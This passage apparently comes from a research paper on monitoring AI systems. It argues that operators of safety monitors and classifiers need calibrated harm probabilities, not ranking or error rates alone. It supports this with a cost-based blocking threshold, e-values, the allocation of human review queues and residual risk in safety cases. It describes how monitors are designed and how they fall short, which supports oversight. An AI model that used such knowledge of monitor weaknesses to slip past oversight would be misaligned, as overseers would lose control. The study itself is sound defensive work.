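The fourth premise fails whenever an operator has to do more than meet an error rate.

Weighing harms of different severity is one such decision. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, H the cost of letting the harm through and C the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless case. Blocking is the better choice if

p > C / (C + H)

If an insult is 10 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the system should block when the probability of an insult is above 9%. If help with a biological weapon is 100,000 times as bad, the system should block when the probability of such help is above about 1 in 100,000. A merged score that only ranks cases isn't enough to tell whether either probability is above its threshold.

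An operator who sets a separate error target for each harm doesn't have to state p, but still needs the same information about costs and base rates to choose sensible targets. Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, which built a rough base rate into the threshold.

E-values can partly get around this problem. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) states that if there are more than two possible actions, or if the losses depend on the data, every decision rule that guarantees risk control must threshold e-values. An operator who chooses between passing, logging, reviewing and blocking could use them to limit the expected loss from acting on harmless cases. E-values would not measure how much harm those actions prevent, which still depends on how common harm is.

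Human review raises a similar problem. Ranking is enough if reviewers work through a single queue and every case matters equally. But suppose there are two queues, one from a monitor on agent sessions, where 1 in 100 is harmful, and one from a monitor on ordinary chats, where 1 in 10,000 is. If both monitors catch 90% of harmful cases and flag 1% of harmless ones, about 48% of the alarms in the first queue are real, compared with 0.9% in the second. Someone who compared only the error rates, which are identical, would have no reason to send reviewers to the first queue.

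A developer also needs probabilities for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Suppose the system handles 100 million exchanges and its monitor stack misses at most 10% of harmful ones. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, up to 1,000 harmful exchanges will get through on average. If 1 in a million is harmful, up to 10 will. The residual risk differs by a factor of 100 under the same guarantee.
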